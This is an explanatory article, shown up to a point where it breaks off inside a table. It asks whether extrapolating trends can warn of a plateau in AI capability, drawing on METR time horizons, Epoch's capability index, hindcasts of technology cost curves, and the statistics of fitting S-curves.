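# Can trend extrapolation detect an impending plateau in AI capability growth?

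## What would a plateau in AI capability look like on a graph?

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by fitting a curve to past data and extending it into the future. It works as long as whatever drove the past growth continues to drive it. The abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have grown quickly and fairly steadily for several years, and many forecasts of AI simply extend that growth. But extrapolation has no obvious way to account for a plateau, meaning a lasting fall in the growth rate to near zero, before it begins to affect the data. Whether extrapolation can still give warning of one depends partly on the mathematics of growth curves and partly on how researchers measure AI.

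### Exponential growth and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, as savings do at a fixed rate of compound interest. The usual way to state the speed is the doubling time, d, which is how long the quantity takes to double:

x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here x₀ is the starting value and t is the time since the start. With a doubling time of seven months, a quantity that starts at 1 reaches 2 after seven months, 4 after fourteen and 8 after twenty-one. Over a year it grows about 3.3-fold.

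On an ordinary scale such a curve soon shoots up so steeply that everything before looks flat. Charts of AI progress therefore often use a logarithmic vertical scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking the logarithm of the formula shows what happens to an exponential on that scale:

log x(t) = log x₀ + t × (log 2)/d

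This is a constant plus a multiple of t, so its graph is a straight line. The slope depends only on the doubling time. A steeper line means faster doubling, and a horizontal line means no growth.

Most growth runs into a limit sooner or later. Bacteria use up the food in their dish; a new appliance reaches nearly every household that wants one. The standard model for this is the logistic curve, or S-curve, which grows almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off:

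x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens. The number k is the proportional growth rate at the start, when the curve is far below the ceiling. The date t₀ marks the inflection point, when growth per unit of time is greatest, and a logistic curve reaches it at exactly half the ceiling. When the curve is at level x, its proportional growth rate is k × (1 − x/L), which is 99% of k at 1% of the ceiling, 90% at 10% of the ceiling, and 50% at the inflection point.

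In this example, the curve doubles about once a year at first, reaches its inflection point in year 6, and levels off toward a ceiling of 100. The last column shows the values if the early doubling continued without a ceiling.

| Year | S-curve | Growth over previous year | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | – | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 97% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 94% | 6.2 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 89% | 12.3 |
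| 4 | 20.0 | 80% | 24.6 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 67% | 49.2 |
| 6 | 50.0 | 50% | 98.5 |
| 7 | 66.7 | 33% | 197 |
| 8 | 80.0 | 20% | 394 |
| 9 | 88.9 | 11% | 788 |

Through year 3 the two curves differ by a tenth or less, and the S-curve roughly doubles every year. By year 6 the exponential is twice as high as the S-curve. The S-curve makes its largest yearly gains, 16.7 points each, in the years just before and just after its inflection point. On a linear scale it therefore looks steepest when its percentage growth rate has already halved.

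On a logarithmic scale, an S-curve starts as a nearly straight line and bends towards the horizontal, slowly and then quickly, so it no longer looks like an S and its inflection point isn't visible. The plateau is the flat stretch at the end of the bend, and the nearly straight part before the bend gives little information about how high the plateau will be.

### Two measures of AI capability

Capability has no standard unit like the kilogram, so the shape of the graph depends on which measure researchers plot. Two measures dominate the discussion of AI trends.

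The first is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks, and for most tasks METR takes an average of their successful times as the length. An AI model then attempts more than a hundred such tasks, several times each. METR fits a curve for the chance of success against task length and finds where it crosses 50%. This curve is also logistic, but it runs over task length rather than calendar time, so it has no bearing on whether progress levels off. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours, since it usually finishes much faster than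 a person would. Nor does it mean the model can do any two-hour job, because the tasks are tidy, self-contained and mostly about software. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the horizon of OpenAI's model o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The task set no longer has enough long tasks, and from May 2026 METR marked any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) judge that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

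The research group Epoch AI takes a different route with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, with a score that runs from 0 to 100%. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 of them in the index. The link between a model's capability C and its score on a benchmark, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

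where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α, its slope, sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Models that took both an easy test and a hard one tie the two tests to the same scale, and so the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even where the two have no useful test in common. Epoch fixed the units by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. There is no maximum. The record in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous high.

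Epoch intends equal steps on its index, the ECI, to be equally impressive, so steady progress appears as a straight line on a linear scale. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. A straight line on the ECI and an exponential in the time horizon therefore show approximately the same trend. The equal steps depend on modelling assumptions, as they do on an IQ scale. The essay *General capability* makes this comparison to criticise the index.

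### Stopping, slowing and running out of questions

Commentators use the word "plateau" for events that have little in common except a curve that looks flatter than before.

In a true plateau, growth falls to near zero and stays there. The time horizon on a logarithmic scale and the ECI on a linear scale would both be flat. A flat stretch can also be temporary, even if it lasts for months. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, GPT-4 scores 126.2 in March 2023 and the next record-holder, Claude 3 Opus, scores 126.5 in February 2024. If the index had existed then, its record would have been flat for almost a year. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the true change over those eleven months may have been larger. But even if the scores are exact, this was not a plateau, because the record reached 130 by June 2024. Starting that September, OpenAI and then other companies released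 "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and the record began to climb by 14 points a year, compared with a trend of 6 points a year for models without that feature.

A slowdown is a lasting fall to a lower but still positive growth rate. On a logarithmic scale, the line keeps rising, but less steeply. One example is the supply of AI chips, which is an input to AI progress and not a measure of capability. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Even at the lower rate, it doubles every nine months. There are hints of further slowing since, but Bogaart and colleagues call them statistically insignificant and think they may reflect a lull between chip generations. A slowdown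 delays milestones but doesn't cancel them. If the doubling time of the time horizon went from seven months to fourteen, a tenfold increase would take nearly four years instead of nearly two.

Benchmark saturation can flatten the curve while capability keeps growing. A test saturates when scores come so near the maximum that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones, and Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. In the formula for the expected score, once C is far above D, the score stays near 100% however much further C rises. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, a model needs about 13 ECI points to go from an expected 20% to an expected 80%. On WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, it needs about 35. At 14 points a year, the best models would cross that range in eleven months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.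 A graph of either score over time would be an S-curve, with an inflection point and a ceiling, even though capability had risen in a straight line throughout. The ceiling of 100% comes from the way the test is scored, and telling it apart from a real limit on capability takes evidence from outside that one curve.

### Forecasting a plateau and detecting one

An observer who looks at the S-curve in the table in year 2, when growth is 94%, and predicts that it will level off near 100 has forecast a plateau. An observer who looks in year 8, when growth is down to 20%, and concludes that the old trend is over has detected a slowdown. Detection is easier because it needs only evidence that the recent growth rate differs from the earlier one, while forecasting needs some sign of the future ceiling, either in the curve itself or in knowledge of its causes. But detection always comes after growth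 has started to slow, and an observer who tries to detect the change sooner by reacting to every weak year will often mistake noise for a change.

Epoch AI has already detected one change of trend in AI data, finding that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. The data include a model released in November 2025, so the analysis came at least nineteen months after the change. Some of that delay was because the index was new in 2025. Detecting a slowdown would pose the same statistical problem.

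Hindcasting tests a forecasting method on historical data. A researcher uses the method to make a forecast from only the data available up to some past date, then compares the forecast with what followed. For AI, that could mean fitting a curve to the time horizons of models released before 2024, extending it, and comparing it with the time horizons of models released in 2025 and 2026.

The difference between forecasting a plateau and detecting one matters to anyone who must commit money early, such as a company deciding how much computing capacity to contract for two years ahead. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. If a company's best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, and the horizon keeps doubling every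 seven months, its model two years from now will have a horizon of about 170 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. The company will then want enough capacity to sell a great deal of labour that no machine can yet supply. If it has ordered too little, it cannot quickly make up the shortfall, because data centres take time to build.

Suppose that capability reaches a plateau next month. The same capacity would then run more copies of roughly today's model, competing with rivals that had two years to catch up. The company would do better to order less capacity, based on demand for what models can already do. Detecting the plateau eighteen months later would be little help, because the company would already have signed the contract and paid for much of the building. Even a rough forecast before it signed could change the size of the order.

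## How well has extrapolation predicted the progress of past technologies?

Price records for many older technologies go back decades, long enough to test whether extrapolating from earlier prices would have predicted later ones. Most of the large tests come from the complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer and his collaborators. These tests draw largely on the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, so their results are not fully independent.

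### Six laws and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting formulas on data from 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. Each data series covers 10 to 39 consecutive years and gives the industry's yearly production and the inflation-adjusted cost (sometimes the price) of one unit. The formulas are named after the people who proposed them. In the table, y is the unit cost, t the year, q that year's production and x the industry's cumulative production to date. The forecaster fits the constants a, b and c to the data.

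| Law | What the cost depends on | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | time | log y = at + b |
| Wright | cumulative production | log y = a log x + b |
| Lagged Wright | cumulative production up to the year before | log y = a log(x − q) + b |
| Goddard | this year's production | log y = a log q + b |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | this year's and earlier production | log y = a log q + c log(x − q) + b |
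| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production | log y = at + c log x + b |

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalised Moore's law in the table is the broader hypothesis that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft in the 1930s, proposed that cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. The usual explanation is learning by doing. Goddard instead credited economies of scale, which make cost depend only on current production. None of the six formulas includes a floor on cost, the counterpart of a ceiling, so all six let the cost keep falling for as long as time passes or production grows.

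For every technology and formula, the researchers ran hindcasts from successive starting years, forecasting the cost in every later year on record. They gave the formulas that use production the actual production figures for those later years, which a real forecaster would not have had. They measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio between actual and forecast cost, so a forecast of double the actual cost counts as much as a forecast of half.

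The Nordhaus formula, which uses both time and cumulative production as predictors, had to be dropped because it fitted past data well but then produced large, erratic forecast errors. This is a sign of overfitting, which happens when a formula is flexible enough to fit accidents in the data. It probably overfitted because cumulative production grew almost exponentially in most industries, so its logarithm rose in nearly a straight line with time. When two predictors move together, a regression can't reliably divide the trend between them, and small fluctuations in the data determine the split. An S-curve runs a similar risk because it has one more constant than an exponential, namely its limit.

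The other five formulas produced 37,745 forecast errors and performed similarly. The square root of the logarithmic error began at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by 0.024 to 0.028 for each year of the forecasting horizon, so a typical forecast was off by about 10% after one year, by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of about 3 after twenty. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula was worse at short horizons, and the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula was worse at long ones. But the errors varied about ten times more between technologies, such as beer and computer memory, than between formulas.

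The near tie between Wright and Moore is odd at first sight, because under Moore's law progress depends only on the calendar and under Wright's law on how much an industry produces. Devendra Sahal had explained it in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g while cost falls exponentially at rate s:

x(t) = A e^(gt) and y(t) = B e^(−st)

Solving the first equation for t and putting the result into the second gives

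y = B (x/A)^(−s/g)

which is Wright's law with the exponent s/g. As long as production grows exponentially, the two laws describe the same curve. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case. They add that telling the laws apart would take enough examples of production that did not, and that their database lacked them.

### A random walk and its error bars

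Nagy and colleagues had fitted straight lines to the logarithm of cost. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, replaced the line with a random walk with drift:

log cost in year t = log cost in year t − 1 + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The volatility K is the standard deviation of the random shock n(t). In a random walk, a year of expensive raw materials raises every later cost, whereas in a model with a fitted line, the cost soon returns to the line. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest cost and extends it at the average past rate.

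That average depends only on the first and last values, because the yearly changes add up to the difference between them. Dividing this difference by the number of changes, m, gives the estimated drift. If a cost falls by 10% a year for eighteen years and then stays flat for two, the estimated drift over the twenty years is still a fall of about 9% a year.

The great advantage of this simple model is that the size of its errors follows from a formula. For a forecast τ years ahead,

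expected squared error = K² (τ + τ²/m)

The first τ in the brackets comes from future shocks. The yearly shocks are independent and each has variance K², so their total variance after τ years is K²τ. This part would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The term τ²/m arises because the forecaster estimates the drift by averaging m yearly changes. That average has variance K²/m, and multiplying it by τ to make the forecast multiplies its variance by τ². The two parts are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the drift contributes more variance than future shocks do.

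K is an estimate too, and a short record can make a technology's progress look much less volatile than it is. Farmer and Lafond multiply the squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3) to correct for this. The factor is 1.12 when m is 20 and 2 when m is 5.

Transistor costs, for example, had a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24 over the whole record. A forecaster with twenty yearly changes who looks ten years ahead expects the logarithm of the cost to fall by 5.0, which is a 148-fold fall in cost. The squared standard error is 0.24² × (10 + 100/20) = 0.86, so the standard error is 0.93 in logarithms, or a factor of 2.5 in cost. One standard error either way gives a range from a 59-fold fall to a 376-fold fall. That range is wide, but planners would still have learned that transistors were about to become much cheaper. The cost of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, fell almost as fast, with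 a drift of −0.45, but its volatility was higher, at 0.38. The corresponding forecast is a 90-fold fall with a standard error of a factor of 4.4, which gives a range from 21-fold to 392-fold.

### Did the errors match the theory?

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs showed a statistically significant fall. Most series are short, so they made each forecast from a past date using only the five yearly changes before it, which left as many later years as possible for testing. This gave them 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 reached no more than twenty years ahead. Milk in the United States, with 79 years of data, supplies about a fifth of those 6,391, and only nine series are long enough to test a forecast twenty years ahead. Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight did not change the overall results.

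The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation. After a year of unusually fast progress, the next year tends to be fast too, so fast and slow years cancel out more slowly. They extended the model so that part of each shock carries over into the next year, with one carry-over parameter for all technologies. They chose a value of 0.63 to fit the errors, and it matched them at nearly every horizon from one to twenty years. But direct estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, a value their tests rejected, and they say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified. The measured size of the errors is therefore more trustworthy than the explanation for it.

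Including the carry-over makes a large difference to the two examples. The table gives one standard error for a ten-year forecast based on twenty yearly changes.

| | Transistors | DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast fall in cost | 148-fold | 90-fold |
| Standard error, basic formula | factor of 2.5 | factor of 4.4 |
| With small-sample correction | factor of 2.7 | factor of 4.7 |
| With small-sample correction and carry-over | factor of 3.7 | factor of 8.0 |

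Two results suggest that the underlying trends were fairly steady. First, errors shrank as the window grew from four yearly changes to sixteen, which would be unlikely if trends changed often, because older data would then be misleading. Second, errors grew more slowly at long horizons than we would expect if the drifts had varied a lot. However, progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years. Some of those technologies may have been slowing down, but there were so few long series that the bias could also come from a handful of cases.

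Farmer and Lafond also found that faster technologies are more volatile. A straight-line fit gives

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (−μ)

so a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year would typically have a volatility near 0.10, and one with a drift of −0.50 a volatility near 0.40. Transistors were much calmer than that and DRAM was about average. They knew of no prior reason to expect the relationship. They suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations. Either way, rapid progress does not stand out from its own noise much better than slow progress does, which also limits how soon anyone can notice a break in the trend.

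### When production stops growing

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Wright's law, also called the experience curve, in the same way. They used 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. The Wright's law forecasts again had the advantage of using actual future production, but they were only slightly more accurate than the Moore's law forecasts. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction.

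Part of the reason is that cumulative production is a running total and therefore smooth. In the beer series, growth in yearly production fluctuated by about nine percentage points, while growth in cumulative production fluctuated by less than two. When cumulative production grows this steadily, it gives a forecaster little information beyond the date. The data fit Sahal's explanation closely. For transistors, dividing the rate at which cost fell by the rate at which cumulative production grew gives an exponent of 0.86, and estimating Wright's law directly gives 0.85.

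Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. In Lafond and colleagues' data on solar modules, cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years and each doubling cut the cost by 23%. If yearly production stopped growing, the next three doublings would take about 3, 6 and 13 years. Over these 22 years, cost would fall to just under half its starting level under Wright's law and to about one-fourteenth under Moore's law. Under Goddard's law, it would stop falling immediately.

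Laws based on production can therefore predict slower progress when production slows. But the forecaster must first predict the slowdown in production, which also requires knowing when a trend will end. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, face this problem with solar and wind. At current growth rates, the two would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their expansion has to slow before then. Solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the cost trend continued according to Moore's law, but $12 to $15 according to Wright's law with plausible deployment paths.

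### Later hindcasts

More recent tests focus on energy. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) used Lafond and colleagues' method to make forecasts from regularly spaced past dates. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% intervals. Forecasts for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, were less accurate, but their intervals were wide because the record was short and volatile. In November 2026, Baumgärtner and Farmer reported that actual renewable costs had still typically stayed within the 95% intervals.

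Other methods did much worse on solar. Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 projections from large energy-economy models for 2010 to 2020. On average, these projections had the cost of solar systems falling by 2.6% a year, and none had it falling by as much as 6%, but it actually fell by 15% a year. Many such models also included a minimum cost for solar, in effect forecasting a plateau, but actual costs have repeatedly fallen below these minimums.

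*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared older forecasts for six energy technologies, made by experts or using Moore's and Wright's laws, with actual costs in 2019. The two laws came closer than the experts, but all methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. The comparison went back at most ten years, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by the Italian climate research centre CMCC. These errors are in the opposite direction to those Farmer and Lafond found at long horizons, so extrapolation does not always overestimate progress.

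Experts may be more useful if they describe a technology instead of forecasting its progress. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 test by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. They then derived a rate of cost decline from the record of similar technologies. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs.

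### What the databases leave out

All of these results describe technologies that someone chose to include. Nagy and colleagues used every series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production. A technology that failed early would rarely leave such a record. Much of the database comes from published studies of experience curves, and researchers tend to pick technologies that have one. Lafond and colleagues warn of a "strong sample bias" for this reason.

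Farmer and Lafond then removed 13 technologies whose improvement was not statistically significant. These include crude oil, petrol, maize, refined sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. At least one, Brazilian ethanol, had been improving. It became about 5% cheaper a year on average, but its price fluctuated too much for the trend to be statistically significant.

This step can remove plateaus from the sample because the test covers each technology's whole record, including the years that the hindcasts then predict. A real forecaster could not have excluded technologies this way in advance. Suppose that a cost falls by 7% a year for ten years and then stays flat, with a volatility of 0.10. If the record ends after ten flat years, the average improvement is normally still large enough to pass. After twenty flat years it normally isn't, and the technology is excluded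 along with its plateau. It is unclear whether this happened to any of the 13 excluded technologies, since the published averages can't distinguish a technology that stalled from one that never improved.

The dates cause a similar problem. Of the 53 remaining series, 39 are chemicals and metals, and many of these stop by the early 1970s because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. If progress in those industries later slowed, the data would not show it. Progress can even reverse, as it did in coal power, where the cost of building plants fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980.

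Way and colleagues think that the vast majority of technologies do not get cheaper at all, and that only a select group improves exponentially at a steady rate. AI has clearly been improving, so the relevant question is how long technologies in that group tend to keep improving. A database that includes technologies only if they improved throughout their record is poor evidence on this, because it leaves out those that stopped improving.

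With a few exceptions, such as milk and cars, the data in these tests also measure what a unit costs, not what it can do. A steady fall in the price of a transistor does not imply that computers steadily gain new abilities. Some research does track performance, and *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) treats the rate of improvement within a field as roughly constant over time. It relies partly on Farmer and Lafond for this, so it is only partly independent evidence. It also cites Clayton Christensen's finding that plateaus in progress on a component were specific to individual firms, which means that a plateau at one company does not imply one across its industry.

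### A plateau inside the error bars

Farmer and Lafond's data contain several clear breaks in trend, but they argue that these breaks "are not so large and so common" that forecasting fails. Although their model has no term for breaks, the measured errors include the effects of the breaks, so the error bars already allow for trends that changed. Their argument is fair for the technologies they kept, because over thousands of forecasts, assuming that the trend would continue worked well enough to be useful.

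These error bars measure how wrong the method tends to be on average, but they don't show when a particular trend will break. They can also be wide enough to hide a plateau. PVC, a common plastic, had a drift of −0.07 and a volatility of 0.06. From five yearly changes, a forecaster would expect its cost to halve in ten years, with a standard error of a factor of 1.8 after both corrections. If the cost had stopped falling on the day of the forecast, the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of 2. That is little more than one standard error, so a complete end to progress would have looked like an ordinary forecasting error.

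Extrapolation can estimate the probability that progress will stall. From 33 yearly changes in cost, Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They based this estimate only on the average and variability of past changes, so it would have been the same even if a physical limit had been one year away.

A formula with a floor could in principle do better, but the few tests on single technologies have had mixed results. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a study of two welding methods in which a flexible S-curve gave the best forecasts for one method and an automated time-series method gave the best forecasts for the other.

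Baumgärtner and Farmer found that extrapolation can also predict a plateau when it is applied to each part of a technology's cost separately. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980. The remaining cost of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, has shown no decline over almost three decades, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install. If both trends continue, turbines will make up a shrinking share of the total cost, so the total will fall more slowly. For example, if the two parts start out equal, the total falls by 2% in the first year but by only about 1% a year 25 years later. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that wind power will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually level off near $35. They forecast no floor for solar power, because both parts of its cost have been falling by about 12% a year.

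Forecasts made the same way but without the most recent data agreed statistically with what followed. But the predicted levelling-off is still decades away, so it can't be tested this way yet. It also depends on installation costs staying flat, which is also an extrapolation.

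## Why can the ceiling of an S-curve not be read from its early part?

The cost formulas in the hindcasts had no floor, so none of them could predict an end to progress. The formula for an S-curve includes a ceiling, and fitting software will estimate it from almost any rising data. But the early part of the curve contains very little information about the ceiling, so an early estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten and still fit the data about as well as the true value.

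### How far an S-curve falls below an exponential

The logistic curve comes from a simple rule about growth. If y is the level of the curve and y′ is its growth per unit of time, then

y′ = k (1 − y/L) y

The bracketed term damps growth, which would otherwise be exponential at the rate k. The ceiling L appears only in this term, so a forecaster can learn about it only by detecting the damping.

The effect of the damping has an exact size. Let E be the exponential that the curve follows at the very beginning, E = L e^(k(t − t₀)). Putting E into the formula for the logistic curve gives

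y = L / (1 + L/E) = E × L/(L + E)

Dividing y by L gives E/(L + E), so the factor L/(L + E) is the same as 1 − y/L. Therefore

y = E × (1 − y/L)

and the curve lies below its original exponential by exactly the fraction y/L. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% too low.

The same algebra gives the time left before the inflection point. The ratio of the distance covered to the distance remaining, y/(L − y), equals E/L, so it doubles once in every early doubling time along the whole curve. This ratio is 1 to 9 at 10% of the ceiling and 1 to 1 at the inflection point, so it has to grow ninefold, which takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2, doubling times. An undamped exponential would rise fivefold, from 10% to 50% of the ceiling, in 2.3 doubling times. The last column of the table uses the seven-month doubling time that METR found for AI time horizons, and the column before it uses a faster doubling time of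 four months.

| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from original exponential | Early doubling times until inflection | Months, at 4 per doubling | Months, at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 | 27 | 46 |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 | 17 | 30 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 | 13 | 22 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.6 | 6 | 11 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The noisier the data, the harder the shortfall is to notice. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) simulates measurements with errors of about 10%. With that much noise, the shortfall when the curve reaches 10% of its ceiling is no larger than an ordinary error in one measurement. Real data can be much noisier. Wagenvoort estimates that world solar capacity has scattered around its fitted S-curve by a factor of about 1.7, enough to hide even a 25% shortfall in any single year.

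Averaging over many measurements reduces the noise, but the forecaster also doesn't know the original exponential and has to estimate it from the same data. A fitted exponential can match most of the damping by growing a little more slowly. If someone fits a straight line to the logarithms of perfect, evenly spaced measurements of a logistic curve from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, the line misses the curve by about 2% at most. The fit gives a doubling time of 7.3 months when the true initial one is seven, and nothing else looks wrong. If the data run to 25% of the ceiling, the largest miss is about 8%, and at 50% it is about 20%.

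### What early data can determine

A model's constants are identifiable if data can determine them in principle. The ceiling of a logistic curve is identifiable in this strict sense, because the curve has three constants and three perfect measurements are enough to calculate them. For example, only one logistic curve passes through 2.439, 4.762 and 9.091 in three successive years, and its ceiling is 100. But if the last measurement is 2% too low, the calculated ceiling is 53, and if it is 2% too high, the ceiling is about 850. If it is 3% too high, the percentage growth rate appears to be rising, and no logistic curve passes through the points. Statisticians call a constant weakly identifiable when very different values of it fit the data almost equally well.

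*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that data from the growth phase contain information about the growth rate but very little about the damping, and that the reverse is true after the inflection point. By the shortfall formula, raising the original exponential E by 1% raises the curve by (1 − y/L)%, while raising the ceiling L by 1% with E fixed raises it by (y/L)%. At 10% of the ceiling, the curve is therefore nine times as sensitive to E as to L. The two sensitivities are equal at the inflection point, and at 90% of the ceiling the curve is nine times as sensitive to L as to E.

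Greatly lowering the ceiling of an S-curve affects its early part more than raising it by the same factor. For a curve at 10% of its ceiling, halving the ceiling would lower the present level by 9%, while doubling it would raise the level by 5% and removing it would raise the level by only 11%. A forecaster can therefore rule out a much lower ceiling long before ruling out a much higher one.

Wagenvoort plots how well different pairs of ceiling and inflection date fit simulated early data. The best fits form a long, flat ridge, which means that many pairs fit about equally well. If the ceiling doubles and the inflection point moves one doubling time later, the early curve barely changes. The date is therefore less uncertain than the ceiling. With a doubling time of seven months, for example, a ceiling ten times higher postpones the inflection point by 23 months.

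A small experiment shows that the ceiling can be hard to estimate even late in the curve. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, drew 16 random points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 and tried to recover the ceiling. With points from before the inflection point only, the software failed to find a best fit. With points up to 88% of the ceiling, the estimates in repeated trials ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and with points up to 95%, from 0.90 to 1.18. This was a harsh test, because an error of 0.05 is several times the height of the curve at its left end. But it was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because the data were known to come from a logistic curve. In a comment on the post, a reader reports repeating the exercise with 10,000 points from the early tail, which determined the growth rate to within about 10% but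 still left the ceiling poorly determined.

### A bias towards an early inflection

Early estimates of the ceiling often err in the same direction, so a forecaster cannot count on them to be right on average. Sandberg and colleagues found that fits tend to place the inflection point close to the latest observation, which puts the ceiling at about twice the current level. Someone who refitted the curve every year could therefore conclude each time that growth was about to slow.

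Wagenvoort measured a milder version of the same bias. The main simulation used S-curves with an early doubling time of 2.3 years and fitted each one to 50 yearly observations, 10,000 times. When the observations ended at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40% of its true value, and the median estimate of the inflection point was seven years after the last observation instead of ten. The bias faded only when the data reached 30% to 40% of the ceiling. Median estimates of the growth rate were within 1% of the true value throughout.

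That simulation used a fitting method designed for the kind of noise in the data. Non-linear least squares, a standard method that fits the S-curve directly to the measurements, gave a median estimate of 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. A few enormous estimates made the average forecast far too high.

Wagenvoort attributes the bias to the geometry of the S-curve and finds it with several kinds of noise and with the Gompertz curve, an S-curve whose inflection point comes at 37% of the ceiling. But with purely proportional errors of 10%, the early estimates of the ceiling were almost unbiased, and Wagenvoort had to raise the errors to 25% to show the bias. Whether a fit to early data produces a low ceiling therefore depends on how noisy the data are and whether the fitting method suits them, and a forecaster with a short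 record often knows neither.

People who use S-curves professionally have noticed the bias too. Theodore Modis, who estimated that he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 of them to historical data, warns in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that a fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. He recommends making several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, "within reason". Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. His correction is also hard for others to check, because it relies on the forecaster's sense of what is reasonable.

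If an S-curve fitted to AI time horizons has its inflection point around the present, that is weak evidence that growth is about to slow. Early data can produce such a fit even when the true inflection point is years away.

### Is the process logistic?

Modis thinks forecasters should state how uncertain their early forecasts are, rather than dismiss such forecasts as useless. To estimate this uncertainty, he and Alain Debecker generated artificial data along known logistic curves, added random errors and made about 35,000 fits (*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, 1994). Their tables show how uncertain the ceiling is, given the share of the curve observed, the error per data point and the confidence level.

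| Share of curve observed | Error per data point | Uncertainty in ceiling | Confidence | Where stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least half | Below 10% | Below 20% | 90% | Debecker and Modis |
| About half | About 10% | 20% | 95% | Modis, in 2007 |

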